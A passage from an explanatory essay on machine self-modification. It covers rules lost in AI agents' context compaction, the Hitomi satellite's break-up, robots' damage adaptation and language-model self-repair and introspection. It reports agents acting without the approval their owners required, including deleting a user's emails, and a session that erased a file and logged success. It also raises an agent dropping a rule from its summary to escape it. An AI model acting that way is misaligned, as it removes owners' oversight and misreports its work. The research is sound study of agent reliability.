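For five of the models, another language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0 per cent when the summary contained the rule and 38 per cent when it did not. These figures include some sessions in which Chen had planted text to influence the summary. A second check, which used three judges on 81 compaction sessions, found rates of 0 and 40 per cent.

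A long conversation might also make a model more likely to break rules that are still in its context, so Chen tested this separately on GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule in a long conversation that had not been compacted. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another continued from it. For the five tasks with company rules, the table gives the share of sessions that ended in a violation.

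| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continued | GLM continued | Claude continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record evidently came from its own summaries, because it broke the rules in about half of the sessions when it continued from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. The acting model also matters, though less. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude did. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failure and the acting model does not. Each percentage comes from only 15 sessions.

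Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, but by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse because of their training. Training shapes the weights, which compaction doesn't change, whereas a company's spending limit exists for the agent only as text that compaction can drop. Yue's instruction also existed only as text.

When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its 30 per cent figure does not predict the rate for any particular product.

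### Long tasks and real users

Chen's sessions are short, and each ends with a request written to test the rule. Salle and colleagues studied agents on tasks that can take hours. They ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, and had them reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs and train small language models.

In the program-rebuilding tasks, the agent could run the original program and read its documentation, but it was not allowed to copy the program or use the internet, and its own version had to be original. These rules appeared only in the first message. After a compaction, the agent still had them only if its summary repeated them.

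Across three models, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, nothing restores it for the next one. But the increase probably also reflects a change in the mix of models behind the later averages. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary and could compact its memory dozens of times in a run. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only 0.51 and compacted far less often, so it contributed little to the later averages. GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76. The models dropped rules even though the summary request explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

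These losses barely showed in task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came early or late. An owner who looks only at the finished work may therefore not notice that an agent has lost its rules. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal stays fixed and the agent can recover most of what it forgot by rereading its own files.

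The agent cannot learn from those files that a user wanted to be asked first. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries that followed omitted 19 per cent of them. They omitted only 6 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. Yue's request to wait for approval was an instruction about how to work.

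These rates depend heavily on the models and the material. *Lost in Compaction* (2026), an earlier study cited by Salle and colleagues, found that only about 17 per cent of user constraints survived. It mostly used open-weight models with smaller context limits, and it simulated compaction by cutting recorded sessions short.

An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it, and the two studies found different rates of violation. In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents broke a rule in 0.6 per cent of cases after a summary had dropped it and in 0.3 per cent after a summary had kept it. In the real sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped and 26 of the 137 that it had kept. Both differences could be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropped rules cause violations. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule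 in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two studies measure. Chen measured how often an agent does something forbidden when asked to do it. In the program-rebuilding tasks, Salle and colleagues counted every rule after every compaction, including long stretches when the agent had no reason to break it. Chen's figure is therefore closer to the risk at a critical moment, while the figure from Salle and colleagues is closer to the rate in everyday use.

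Even so, agents in the real sessions violated 19 per cent of the relevant constraints that their summaries had kept. In Chen's experiment, no agent broke a rule that it could still see in full, but Chen's rules are short and clear, and real users often write less precisely. The agent might have disobeyed Yue's instruction even if the summary had included it.

### Putting the rules back

The harness sends a system message, a block of standing instructions, to the model with every request. When Chen put a rule there, compaction did not increase violations. Compaction increased violations of the same rule by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The system message is safer because many harnesses summarise only the conversation and leave this block unchanged, so the summarising model cannot drop the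 rule.

Not every rule can go in the system message, because users give new instructions as they work. Chen proposes a remedy called constraint pinning, in which the harness copies each rule into a separate store, adds it word for word after every compaction and checks that it is there. This brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It also did not make the agents too cautious, as those with pinned rules carried out 99 per cent of similar requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90 per cent for agents that had the rule in an uncompacted conversation.

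Pinning requires a rule that someone has stated and the harness can quote. Yue's instruction qualifies, but an unwritten habit of always asking first, built up over weeks, does not. The harness must also identify which sentences are standing rules and when they expire. If it pinned "don't action until I tell you to" and Yue later approved the deletions, it would need to remove the rule, or the agent would go on waiting.

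Some products already reload certain instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a rule in the project's main instruction file survives compaction. But a rule that loads only when the agent opens a particular kind of file becomes part of the conversation, so the summary may omit it. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist into the main file.

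Yue's agent took a similar step after the deletions by writing a rule in its long-term memory file that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that this file survives compaction. But OpenClaw is supposed to load it only in the owner's private sessions, so a rule that should apply everywhere would be better in the main instruction file.

### The six questions

If Yue's explanation is right, the six questions have these answers.

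1. Did the system's own action cause the change? Yes, provided the harness is part of the system. The agent filled its context by reading her mail, the harness started the compaction, and, with default settings, the same model wrote the summary.
2. Did the change reach what fixes later behaviour? Yes. The weights stayed the same, but the agent stopped waiting for approval. It therefore modified itself in the wide sense, though the effect might have ended with the session.
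3. Did the system represent that effect beforehand? There is no sign that it did. The harness only counts tokens, and nobody has shown that the model predicted what leaving out the instruction would do.
4. Did it act for the sake of that effect? Almost certainly not. By Ward and colleagues' test, the harness would have compacted the conversation even if the instruction had been about to disappear anyway, because it needed the space.
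5. Can it detect, remember and reverse the change? Probably not by itself, because the instruction was also its evidence that there had been one.
6. Was the change authorised? Compaction is on by default, so using OpenClaw arguably permits it. But only Yue could lift the requirement to wait for approval, and she had not done so.

The aim of compaction can vary by design. Salle and colleagues mention a system called SelfCompact, in which the model decides when and how to compact. If it compacts to make room for more work, the shortening is deliberate self-modification, but it can still lose a rule by accident. They also suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in its summary. Omitting a rule to escape it would also be deliberate self-modification, but their data cannot show whether this happened.

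An assistant that deliberately deletes the instruction to ask before acting and one that loses it in a summary continue from the same text, so the motive makes no difference to what they do next. That text doesn't show whether someone deleted the instruction or a summariser missed it.

### Losing the evidence along with the rule

An agent has to compare its current instructions with a record of the earlier ones to notice that a rule is missing. When a user states a rule only in conversation, that sentence is usually the only record of it in the context. If the summary omits the rule, it will look much like a summary of a session that never had it.

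According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asked the agent after the deletions whether it remembered that she had told it not to act until she approved. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If true, this contradicts her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction. But her question restated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same answer without remembering it.

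A harness can leave signs that text is missing. The later version of OpenClaw counts compactions and shows a warning when a summary fails its quality checks. If the summary takes too long to produce, the harness may remove the older messages without summarizing them. It then leaves a note of how many it removed, but doesn't post a notice in the chat. The agent can learn from the note that messages are gone, but not whether they contained a rule or an old newsletter.

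A full record kept outside the context can restore more, as an accident with a file shows. Bob is an AI agent that runs many sessions a day, keeps its memory in files and publishes a blog. *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026) describes a session that was supposed to add a test result to a list of ideas for future work, but instead overwrote the whole file with that one result and erased 248 lines. No error appeared, and the session recorded its work as a success.

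A later session discovered the problem when it ran a program that compares news items with the list. The program reported 20 new items and none already on the list, which was implausible after months of tracking. The files were under Git, which stores every saved version, and its history showed which change had removed the text. Bob reports restoring the list and adding the new result in about ten minutes. The agent's own account is the only source for this, but its owner could check the main facts against the old versions in Git.

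The Git history contained the lost text and showed when it had disappeared and which session had removed it. Restoring the text could not undo anything the agent had done while the list was empty.

A transcript on disk could do the same for a lost instruction. Comparing Yue's transcript with the summary would test her explanation by showing whether compaction removed her instruction. But an agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but task scores were no better than with ordinary summaries. A program could compare every new summary with the owner's original instructions, whether or not the agent suspected that one was missing.

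## A satellite that misread its own motion, and robots that relearn to walk

An agent that has lost a rule and every sign of having had it carries on as if nothing were wrong. A machine can also fail in the opposite way, by detecting a fault that doesn't exist and trying to correct it. The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi did this on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch, and broke apart before noon. Hitomi had a false self-model, unlike AIXI, which risks dropping an anvil on itself because it has no self-model at all.

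### How Hitomi came to spin

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) operated the satellite, and JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from radio data, observations from the ground and simulations.

Hitomi had to hold still while it observed distant objects. A gyroscope unit measured how fast the satellite was turning, but with a small, steady error of about 0.3 degrees an hour. A star tracker, which recognises the positions of stars, showed which way the satellite was pointing. The control software compared the two to estimate the gyroscope's error, then subtracted that estimate from later readings. The estimate was part of Hitomi's self-model because it described one of the satellite's instruments.

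The events probably went as follows, in Japanese time.

1. At 3:22 am, Hitomi finished turning from the Crab Nebula towards a distant galaxy. After every such turn, the software restarted its estimate of the gyroscope's error, using settings that made the estimate jump at first and then settle as star data came in.
2. At about 4:10, the star tracker found its stars and the estimate jumped to 21.7 degrees an hour. The tracker then lost them again. Without new data, the estimate stayed where it was.
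3. The gyroscope was correctly reporting almost no rotation. After subtracting the false error, the software calculated that the satellite was turning at 21.7 degrees an hour. To stop this, it changed the speed of the reaction wheels, which are heavy wheels that turn the satellite one way when they speed up the other way. Hitomi began to turn at about 22 degrees an hour. The gyroscope's reading and the supposed error now cancelled out, so the software calculated that the satellite was still.
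4. The star tracker recovered about four minutes after it had first found its stars. An error of 21.7 degrees an hour adds up to 1 degree in less than three minutes, and the software ignored the tracker whenever the two disagreed by more than 1 degree. It therefore rejected the correct readings for hours.
5. The solar panels turned away from the sun. The electromagnets that normally relieve the wheels of excess momentum stopped working properly, because the software was wrong about which way the satellite faced. By 10:00, the wheels held 112 newton metre seconds of momentum, close to their limit of 120.
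6. A few minutes later, the wheels passed the limit and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. The thrusters should have stopped the rotation. But the table that converts a desired push into firing times contained numbers with the wrong sign, so they made the satellite spin faster.
7. At about 10:37, both solar panels and a long extendable boom broke off. In simulations, the panels fail at 150 degrees a second, or one full turn every 2.4 seconds.

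Data from the satellite confirmed the figure of 21.7 and the rejection of the star readings. The last contact ended at 10:04, so the account of the thrusters is based on simulation.

### What the machine got wrong and what people got wrong

| Stage | What the satellite did | What people had done |
|---|---|---|
| False estimate | Kept an error estimate of 21.7 degrees an hour when star data stopped | Chose settings that made the estimate overshoot, to save observing time |
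| No correction | Rejected correct star readings | Told the software to trust the gyroscope in a conflict, and left the sun sensor out of its fault checks |
| Build-up of momentum | Kept turning for almost six hours | Used foreign ground stations to measure the orbit without monitoring the satellite's condition |
| Final spin | Fired thrusters in the wrong direction | Entered the wrong signs and uploaded them without a simulation |

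JAXA found it very unlikely that the gyroscope or the control computer had failed. The star tracker did behave unexpectedly, but it had already lost its stars or sent invalid data in 19 earlier events since launch. Its default settings, which engineers had not yet adjusted, left it with too few bright stars in some parts of the sky.

The error in the thruster table was four weeks old. Extending the boom had changed the satellite's balance, so the thrusters needed new settings. An operator at a support company, who was doing the task for the first time and had no manual, didn't know to make one program's negative numbers positive before entering them into the next. The operator asked a colleague to run the simulator but didn't explain that the new settings needed checking. The agency sent the settings to Hitomi on 28 February without a final check, and they did no harm until the satellite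 needed its thrusters.

Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* attributes the loss to shortcuts and human error. That fairly summarizes the table's last column but omits the reason for many of the choices. JAXA found that the project had set detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety. For most of the morning, the satellite did what its designers had specified, so Floridi and colleagues would blame the design rather than a software malfunction.

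### Self-damage by way of correction

Hitomi's software issued each command that morning to hold the satellite steady or make it safe. It would have had no reason to change the speed of the wheels if it had already calculated that the satellite was still, so by Ward and colleagues' test it acted to stop a rotation. It neither aimed at the break-up nor predicted it, which makes the loss accidental self-damage. In Austin's terms it was a mistake, because the wheels moved as commanded but the commands rested on a false estimate of the satellite's motion.

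Hitomi used two false descriptions of itself. It had calculated one, the estimate of its gyroscope's error, and people had supplied the other, the thruster table. When Hitomi entered safe mode, it also switched to a backup computer, and JAXA notes that such a switch resets the error estimate. The satellite had therefore probably discarded the false estimate shortly before the false table destroyed it.

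Hitomi's sun sensor could have exposed the problem much earlier. The designers had left it out of the fault checks because it was accurate only within 20 degrees of the sun, while the satellite normally worked at up to 30 degrees. They wanted to avoid needless interruptions to observing. The software instead calculated the sun's direction from its own estimate of how the satellite was pointing, so the check included the same error it was meant to detect. According to JAXA, a sensor with a wider view would have triggered a milder safe mode, in which the wheels alone could have steadied the satellite. The agency now recommends that, when star data are missing, spacecraft check their orientation against an independent measurement, such as a sun sensor reading or the power from the solar panels.

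### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a robot that looked for evidence that its self-model was wrong. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together.

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A program generates 15 models of the body that could explain the readings.
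3. The program searches for the movement on which these models disagree most, and the robot performs it.
4. The program revises the models to fit the new reading. The cycle repeats until the robot has made 16 movements.
5. Using the most accurate model, the program searches in simulation for a way to move forward, and the robot tries it.
6. If later readings are unexpected, or if someone sends a signal, the cycle starts again from the best model so far.

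The intact robot found the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 attempts. When it chose its movements at random instead, it succeeded in 7 or 8 of 30, depending on how it processed the data.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. After 16 more movements, the robot's estimate of the leg's new length, 9.7 cm, was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the two random methods. The task was easier than before because the program kept its existing arrangement of limbs and changed only their sizes. The robot then moved forward with a new gait, but the researchers did not report how much of its speed it regained.

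The robot made 16 real movements, while nearly 300,000 model evaluations ran in simulation. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier methods might need hundreds of thousands of real trials, during which a planetary rover "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

The robot could not look up its true shape, but it could measure how much its models disagreed. When they disagreed more, they tended to be less accurate, though the correlation was modest (0.43). Hitomi also had two sources that disagreed, but its software discarded one of them.

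Later robots build self-models from other kinds of evidence. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a three-dimensional model of a robot's whole body that can detect and identify a broken motor or a changed shape. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson reduced the evidence required to a short video of the robot moving. A camera may show several bodies, so the robot has to identify its own. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a humanoid robot can do this by checking which body moves when it sends a command.

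Even 16 test movements might be too many for a badly injured robot. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids random test movements for this reason. The damaged robot walks with its usual gait while a sensor on its body records its motion, and a program compares the recording with simulations of likely injuries to work out which limbs are missing. With this method, the robot can't choose the most informative movement, and walking on a broken leg still carries some risk.

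### A robot that searches for a gait that works

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, took a different approach, in which the robot never works out what is wrong. Their robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its speed. Before the robot walked, a program spent about two weeks simulating 40 million gaits. The program sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg, and kept the fastest gait of each type. It found gaits for about 13,000 of the 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types.

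This map of gaits then guides the robot when something goes wrong.

1. The robot senses that its performance has dropped.
2. It chooses a gait from the map, favouring those with a high predicted speed and those whose speed is uncertain.
3. It walks with that gait for a few seconds and measures its speed.
4. It corrects the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones.
5. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

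The correction in step 4 is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p).

Here μ(x) is the new predicted speed of gait x, and P(x) is its speed in simulation. The lists m and p hold the measured and simulated speeds of the gaits tested so far. The vector k gives the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the matrix K gives the similarities among the tested gaits, with an allowance for measurement noise.

Suppose a gait that relies on a missing leg reached 0.30 metres a second in simulation but only 0.05 in reality. After this single test, and ignoring noise, the robot lowers its predicted speed for every gait by the shortfall of 0.25 multiplied by that gait's similarity to the one it tested. The prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.8 falls from 0.29 to 0.09, while for one with a similarity of 0.1 it falls only from 0.25 to 0.225. The robot will therefore try a different type of gait next. One failed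 test can rule out hundreds of gaits that use the missing leg, although nothing in the program records that a leg is missing.

Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of the method on the real robot, 40 for each condition. The table gives median speeds in metres a second. Engineers designed the standard gait by hand. The last column compares the robot's speed after the search with the speed it reached after the same search when intact.

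| Condition | Standard gait | Gait after search | Share of intact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

For the four injuries, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight tests. With a leg cut in half, the robot walked as fast as an intact one using the standard gait, partly because the standard gait had room for improvement. The method also worked for 14 kinds of broken joints on a robotic arm, usually in less than 30 seconds.

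### Recovery in 2026

A gait that works for a few seconds may fail later, and each test leaves the robot in a new position, where the next test has to start. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied both problems in a simulated six-legged robot. The method predicts how each gait will hold up over repeated use and treats uncertain predictions cautiously. The gaits it chose scored 0.106 higher than those from a method loosely modelled on Cully's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed, direction, energy use and stability. Very poor final gaits were 28 percentage points less common. Scores remained low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg.

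Kim's method receives information about the damage, including which leg it affects, while the comparison method does not. Some of the gain could come from having this diagnosis, although Kim's own experiments most clearly support the cautious treatment of uncertainty as the cause. The final gait was 0.086 better than that of a robot that kept its old gait, but the average over the whole recovery, including the search's failed tests, was not clearly different.

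In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot with a soft wrist. Six flexible plastic lattices move the wrist, and the robot estimates the forces on it from how the lattices deform. A cut or melted lattice deforms differently, which makes those estimates wrong. The researchers first trained a model on lattices they had cut and burnt. After new damage, a program blends 30 of the model's predictions, each for a different state of damage, until the blend matches the measured forces. This takes 60 seconds of data and less than 5 seconds of calculation on a laptop.

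The robot then had to trace a curved surface by feel. Before the damage, it stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the researchers burnt one lattice and cut another, it failed before the end. Once it had adapted, it again stayed in contact for 85 per cent, averaged over three attempts. The measured forces came from a separate sensor outside the wrist, so the robot didn't diagnose itself alone.

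The method corrects the self-model in the same way after damage and after repair. When the researchers glued cut lattices back together, the stiffness still differed from the original by about 9 per cent, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the self-model needed correcting again. Avtges and colleagues also found that a partly broken lattice can give better force readings than an intact one, probably because it behaves more like a simple spring.

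*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that retrains itself. The researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walking robot. The system quickly detected the change and began to adapt, and within two minutes of simulated time most performance measures were returning towards their earlier values.

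### The injury and the response to it

The researchers caused the injuries in these experiments, so the injuries were neither self-damage nor self-modification. The new gait is a separate change, which the robot produces by its own process and adopts for its speed, and which affects how it walks from then on. The same would be true of the gait if the robot had broken its own leg in a fall. Hitomi, by contrast, was undamaged until its own response damaged it.

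Ward and colleagues' test supports calling the new gait deliberate. If the hexapod's speed had returned by itself, the robot would have had no drop in performance to react to and would have kept its old gait. It therefore switched gaits to recover its speed, which is an effect on itself.

In Everitt and colleagues' strict sense, the hexapod has only learned, because its original program would choose the same gait if given the record of its tests. But for an owner, the current gait is one of the parts that determine what the robot will do, and the robot has replaced it on purpose. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* instead contrasts a software agent, which can modify its own code, with a humanoid, which also has to keep its model of its body up to date. A wrong body model will misdirect even a perfect controller, as it did with Hitomi.

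### Repair without a diagnosis

Bongard's robot could represent a shortened leg, whereas Cully's could represent only that certain gaits were slower than predicted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes Cully's method as assuming that a robot can recover without knowing the cause of the damage. The results show that it often can. It is less clear whether a robot that never represents that it is damaged is repairing itself.

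One reason to deny that this is repair is that the search does the same thing when nothing is broken. It found a gait for the intact robot that was about 30 per cent faster than the standard one, and Cully and colleagues also used it to adapt the robot to slopes. A drop in speed could come from a lost leg or a steeper hill, and the robot can't tell which. On this view, the robot is tuning its walk, and only an observer who knows about the missing leg would call that a repair.

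But the same objection applies to Bongard's robot. A short leg is damaged only if it should be longer, and the robot's model includes the leg's length but not what that length should be. Neither robot represents damage as such. Both compensate for the broken leg by restoring a function without repairing the leg itself. Parts of a neural network can likewise compensate for a missing part, and we don't need to assume that they represent the loss.

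To change itself deliberately, a robot has to represent what the change will do for it, but it doesn't have to represent what went wrong. Cully's robot predicts the speed of each gait and chooses accordingly, so it restores its own walking by deliberate self-modification, in the owner's sense, without diagnosing the damage. This can reasonably be called "repair" if the word means restoring a function, but not if it means fixing the broken part.

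A diagnosis is still useful for other things. Bongard's robot could use its model to plan movements it had never tried, and an engineer could see from the model which leg to replace. Cully's robot had no way to report its injury, but an engineer could probably have worked it out from the robot's map. After the robot lost its middle left leg, the good gaits that remained in the map were mostly those that used that leg least.

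Self-diagnosis can also be wrong, which Cully and colleagues give as one reason why robots that rely on it often fail to recover. Their method avoids this risk by testing each gait and measuring the speed it produces, but that works only if the measurement is correct. A robot with a faulty camera could settle on a poor gait. Hitomi also checked its correction by the result, but it wrongly calculated that it had stopped turning.

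## Whether language models notice and repair damage to themselves

Cully's robot regained much of its speed without recording that it had lost a leg. Similarly, language models often still give the right answer after researchers disable part of the network. Unlike the robot, a language model can answer questions about what happened to it.

Suppose a memory fault corrupts some of a model's weights. The model compensates if its answers stay right, or nearly right. It detects the fault if it registers that its processing is abnormal. It identifies the cause if it attributes the problem to its weights rather than, say, a badly worded question. It corrects the fault if it removes the fault or undoes its effects. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, as people can. Someone may limp for weeks without noticing, or feel a pain and blame the wrong joint.

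### Removing parts of a network

To find out what part of a network does, researchers often disable it and see what changes, a method called ablation. They usually replace the part's output during a run with zeros, an average, or its output on an unrelated text, which leaves the stored weights unchanged.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of neurons that processes the result. Every part adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score each possible next token. A part's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right token's score by itself. If nothing else in the network reacted, removing the part would lower the score by that amount.

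When part of a language model is disabled, the leading token's score often falls by less than that part had contributed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled the attention heads one layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more than before, and late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

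This model compensated for damage even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might teach the network to manage without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may also occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families as the models processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct next token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model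 predicted better without the head.

Some of this repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by S, a measure of the total's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and the division magnifies everything that remains. The score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

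Suppose the old score was 10, the head added 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of −0.5, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that subtract part of what an earlier head adds. If the head adds 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.7, together they contribute 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They came to think that much of the self-repair might be a side effect of other mechanisms, though they don't claim to have explained all of it.

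### Counterweights that were there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They turned a signal down gradually, because removing a part completely cannot show whether another part switches on in response or was already counteracting the first.

They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, to 1 for normal, 0 for no signal, −1 for the signal of the opposite verdict, and values in between. The contribution E of a later part to the verdict was roughly

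E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent and γ is a fixed number. If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the intact model, the part contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it opposes the verdict. With the signal gone, it contributes 0.5 and supports the verdict. It seems to have come to the rescue, but it has followed the same formula throughout.

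The measurements fell close to straight lines, whereas a true backup would stay level until the signal failed and then rise. Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 followed the formula, 52 of them as counterweights. The strength of a part's response also correlated with how closely its weights aligned with those of the neurons that sent the signal. The researchers could calculate this alignment without running the model.

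This is good evidence that compensation comes from fixed connections, at least on this task. Ahmad and colleagues measured a single word of output and chose parts whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. They tested a different task in an older model, GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

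This kind of compensation is not deliberate repair, since it happens within a single pass through fixed weights, and a counterweight behaves the same way whether or not anything is broken. Cully's robot kept its new gait, but the network runs exactly as before once the researchers stop interfering, so it has not modified itself even in the wide sense. Compensation can be a drawback for an owner, because a model that still answers correctly gives no sign that part of it has failed.

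### Asking a model whether something has changed

To test whether a model can notice a change inside itself, researchers need to know exactly what changed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made the changes himself in several of Anthropic's Claude models.

1. He recorded a model's internal activity when it read "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
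2. He told the model that researchers might plant a thought in its network, and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model answered, he added the pattern to its activity at one layer. A layer about two-thirds of the way through worked best.
4. A second model graded the answer. To succeed, the model had to report a planted thought before mentioning the word, identify the concept correctly and write coherently.

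Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and the newest in the test, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never reported one, though the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3 per cent.

Planting a concept is a mild and orderly kind of interference. Random patterns are probably closer to what a fault would produce, and Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength. Very strong patterns overwhelmed the models. For example, one with "vegetables" planted in it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Knowing about the experiment also helped. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the planted concept.

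Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Google's Gemma3-27B and found that detection depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers also removed the pattern of activity that leads the model to refuse requests, because they suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained specifically to notice such interference.

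| Model | Reported a planted pattern when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B with its refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained for the task | 95.5% | 0% |

Before post-training, Gemma said yes about equally often in both conditions, so its answers were uninformative. The third row suggests that the ordinary model detects many changes it does not report. Ablation made the model better at detecting interference, although it usually makes a model worse at something. Even so, the altered Gemma correctly named the planted concept in only 24.1 per cent of trials.

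### What else could produce a correct report

A model might work out that something is wrong by reading its own strange answer. In one of Lindsey's trials, for example, a model denied having a planted thought, wrote the unrelated word "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Lindsey did not count such cases. *Latent Introspection* (2026) goes further by planting the pattern only while a Qwen model processes the first turn of a conversation. The model could still detect the pattern when asked about it later, after it was no longer active. So inference from the model's own output probably doesn't explain the main results, though it could help a damaged model in practice.

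Another possibility is that the interference merely makes a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey planted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald tested more specific versions of this explanation in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) and found that results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some evidence of introspection remained after all their controls. In *Latent Introspection*, background information about introspection reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent but raised Qwen's.

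*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models detect the interference and asks what this detection consists of. A model might represent that its state is unusual, or it might only be sensitive to irregularity and report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found mechanisms in Gemma that could fit either account. Some features in the network respond to planted patterns and suppress other features that normally produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

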